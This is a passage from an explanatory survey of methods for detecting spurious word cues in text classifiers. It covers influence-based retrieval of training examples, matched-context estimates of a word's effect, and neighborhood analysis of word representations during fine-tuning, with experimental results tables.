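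In one clear case, reading whole retrieved examples revealed a previously unknown cue. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that a misclassified question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" tended to retrieve training questions of the same form. They rewrote such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but BERT changed only 23 percent of its answers. Highlighting words could not have revealed this cue, because it is the structure of the question. However, they retrieved the examples by normalized influence, so this is only indirect evidence that neighbors can reveal such cues.

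In tweets that a classifier labels toxic, the combined method flagged "white", "you" and "!", among other tokens. Hiding "white" changed the prediction in 33.3 percent of the tweets that contain it, "you" in 13.6 percent and "!" in 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random token. The classifier therefore depends on these tokens, but they may not all be spurious cues, since "you" may be more common in real insults too.

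They also tested whether people can find cues this way. They planted cues in IMDB reviews, for example by inserting certain neutral adjectives only into positive reviews, and recruited nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. Each student did three tasks, using a different method for each, and saw ten misclassified reviews per task. The students could also test their own inputs on the classifier.

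| What the students saw | Cues identified (%) | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only whole training reviews almost never found the cue, and most of them gave up early. With nine sessions per method, the difference between 31.6 and 47.0 percent could easily be chance, but 3.7 percent is very poor. This makes it less surprising that Wallace and colleagues did not find interpretable neighbors. However, their SST sentences were much shorter than IMDB reviews, and the retrieval here again used influence instead of distance.

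### Matching sentences without the word

The neighbors considered so far may all contain the suspected word, which makes it hard to know whether the word matters. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, instead look for neighbors that lack it. Their main example is "Spielberg", which predicts positive reviews well because critics like many of Steven Spielberg's films, though the name itself expresses no opinion.

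For each sentence with the word, they take up to five words on either side and search for the most similar context in a sentence without it. They measure similarity with a pretrained BERT. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the word's estimated effect is the average difference between the labels of the sentence and its match:

τ = (1/N) Σ (label of sentence − label of match)

"Under the direction of Spielberg", from a positive sentence, matches "under the direction of Kevin" in another positive sentence, so the difference between their labels is 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", also from a positive sentence, matches "it's rare to see a movie that" in a negative sentence, so the difference is 2. If "Spielberg" occurred in four positive sentences and three of their matches were also positive, the average difference, τ, would be 0.5. A τ near 0 suggests that the word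 is a spurious cue, while a τ near 2 suggests that it is a genuine sign of praise.

Good matches don't always exist, so Wang and Culotta don't rely on τ alone. They had people label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, then trained a second classifier to tell them apart using τ, the closeness of the matches and several other features. In the film reviews, it rated a random spurious word more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one 77.6 percent of the time. The figure ranged from 65.7 to 82.3 percent on the other three datasets, and guessing would give 50. Many of the mistakes were on words too rare to have good matches.

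They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from a classifier that uses only word counts. This improved performance by up to 20 points on reviews where the cue misleads, such as negative ones that mention Spielberg, but reduced it by about as much on reviews where the cue helps. Cues help more often than they mislead, so average performance also fell, and the improved classifier would look worse on an ordinary test set.

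The search compares contexts using a general-purpose BERT and takes labels from the dataset, so it doesn't reveal what any particular network has learned. It can show that "Spielberg" is a poor reason to call a review positive, but a separate test is needed to show that a network uses the word.

### How a word's own neighbors change

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examine how the network represents individual words. They feed it one word at a time, average the last layer's outputs to get a vector for that word, and find the other vocabulary words with the most similar vectors. They do this before and after fine-tuning (training a pretrained network on the task) to see how the word's position changed.

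Amazon reviews were first filtered so that "movie" occurred only in negative ones and "book" only in positive ones. Before fine-tuning, the neighbors of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The same kind of change occurred in SST without any filtering. There, 92 percent of the examples containing "Spielberg" are positive, and the name's neighbors changed from similar-sounding names such as "Spiegel" and "Rosenberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

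To measure the change, they take the word's 100 nearest neighbors before and after fine-tuning and pass each one to a reference classifier f* trained on unfiltered data:

spurious score = (1/100) Σ |f*(neighbor i before) − f*(neighbor i after)|

Here f* is the probability, in percent, of one of the two classes. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "Film" is a good control because it means nearly the same as "movie" but the filtering did not tie it to a label. It scored 0.03 in both cases.

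Chew and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the problem by making the network represent spurious words much like genuine ones, and they address it by limiting how far fine-tuning can change the pretrained network. The table shows four ways to do this on the filtered Amazon reviews. The first accuracy is for test reviews filtered in the same way, and the second is for unfiltered reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

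| Training | Filtered (%) | Unfiltered (%) | Score of "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 67.4 |
| Pretrained network frozen | 89.5 | 77.3 | 0 |
| Penalty for changing word vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 2.28 |
| Penalty for changing weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 4.83 |
| Learned prompt, network frozen | 94.2 | 92.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 0.09 |

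All four remedies help a great deal, and the best comes within 3 points of a network trained on unfiltered data. But among the remedies, the score doesn't predict robustness. Two of them score 0 because they leave the pretrained network unchanged, yet their accuracies on unfiltered reviews differ by more than 15 points. The movement of a word's neighbors is therefore a sign of the problem but can't fully explain it, because the classifier on top of a frozen network can still learn to use "movie".

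A one-word input is very unlike a review, so Hase and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs also applies here. "Spielberg" may lie near words of praise when it is the whole input but have little effect in a full sentence.

Chew and colleagues also used the score to search for unknown spurious cues. There is normally no clean data for training a reference classifier, so they used the possibly biased network itself. On SST, human annotators agreed that 60 percent of the ten highest-scoring words and 53 percent of the top 50 were spurious, compared with 40 and 32 percent for an earlier method. In the toxicity data, the highest-scoring word was "Canada", whose neighbors had changed from other countries to insults.

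About half of the flagged words are wrong, so someone still has to test each candidate. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in inference and toxicity classifiers, makes this a separate stage between finding the cues and correcting the classifier. It uses language models to write altered versions of the examples, then tests whether a suspected cue changes the classifier's predictions.
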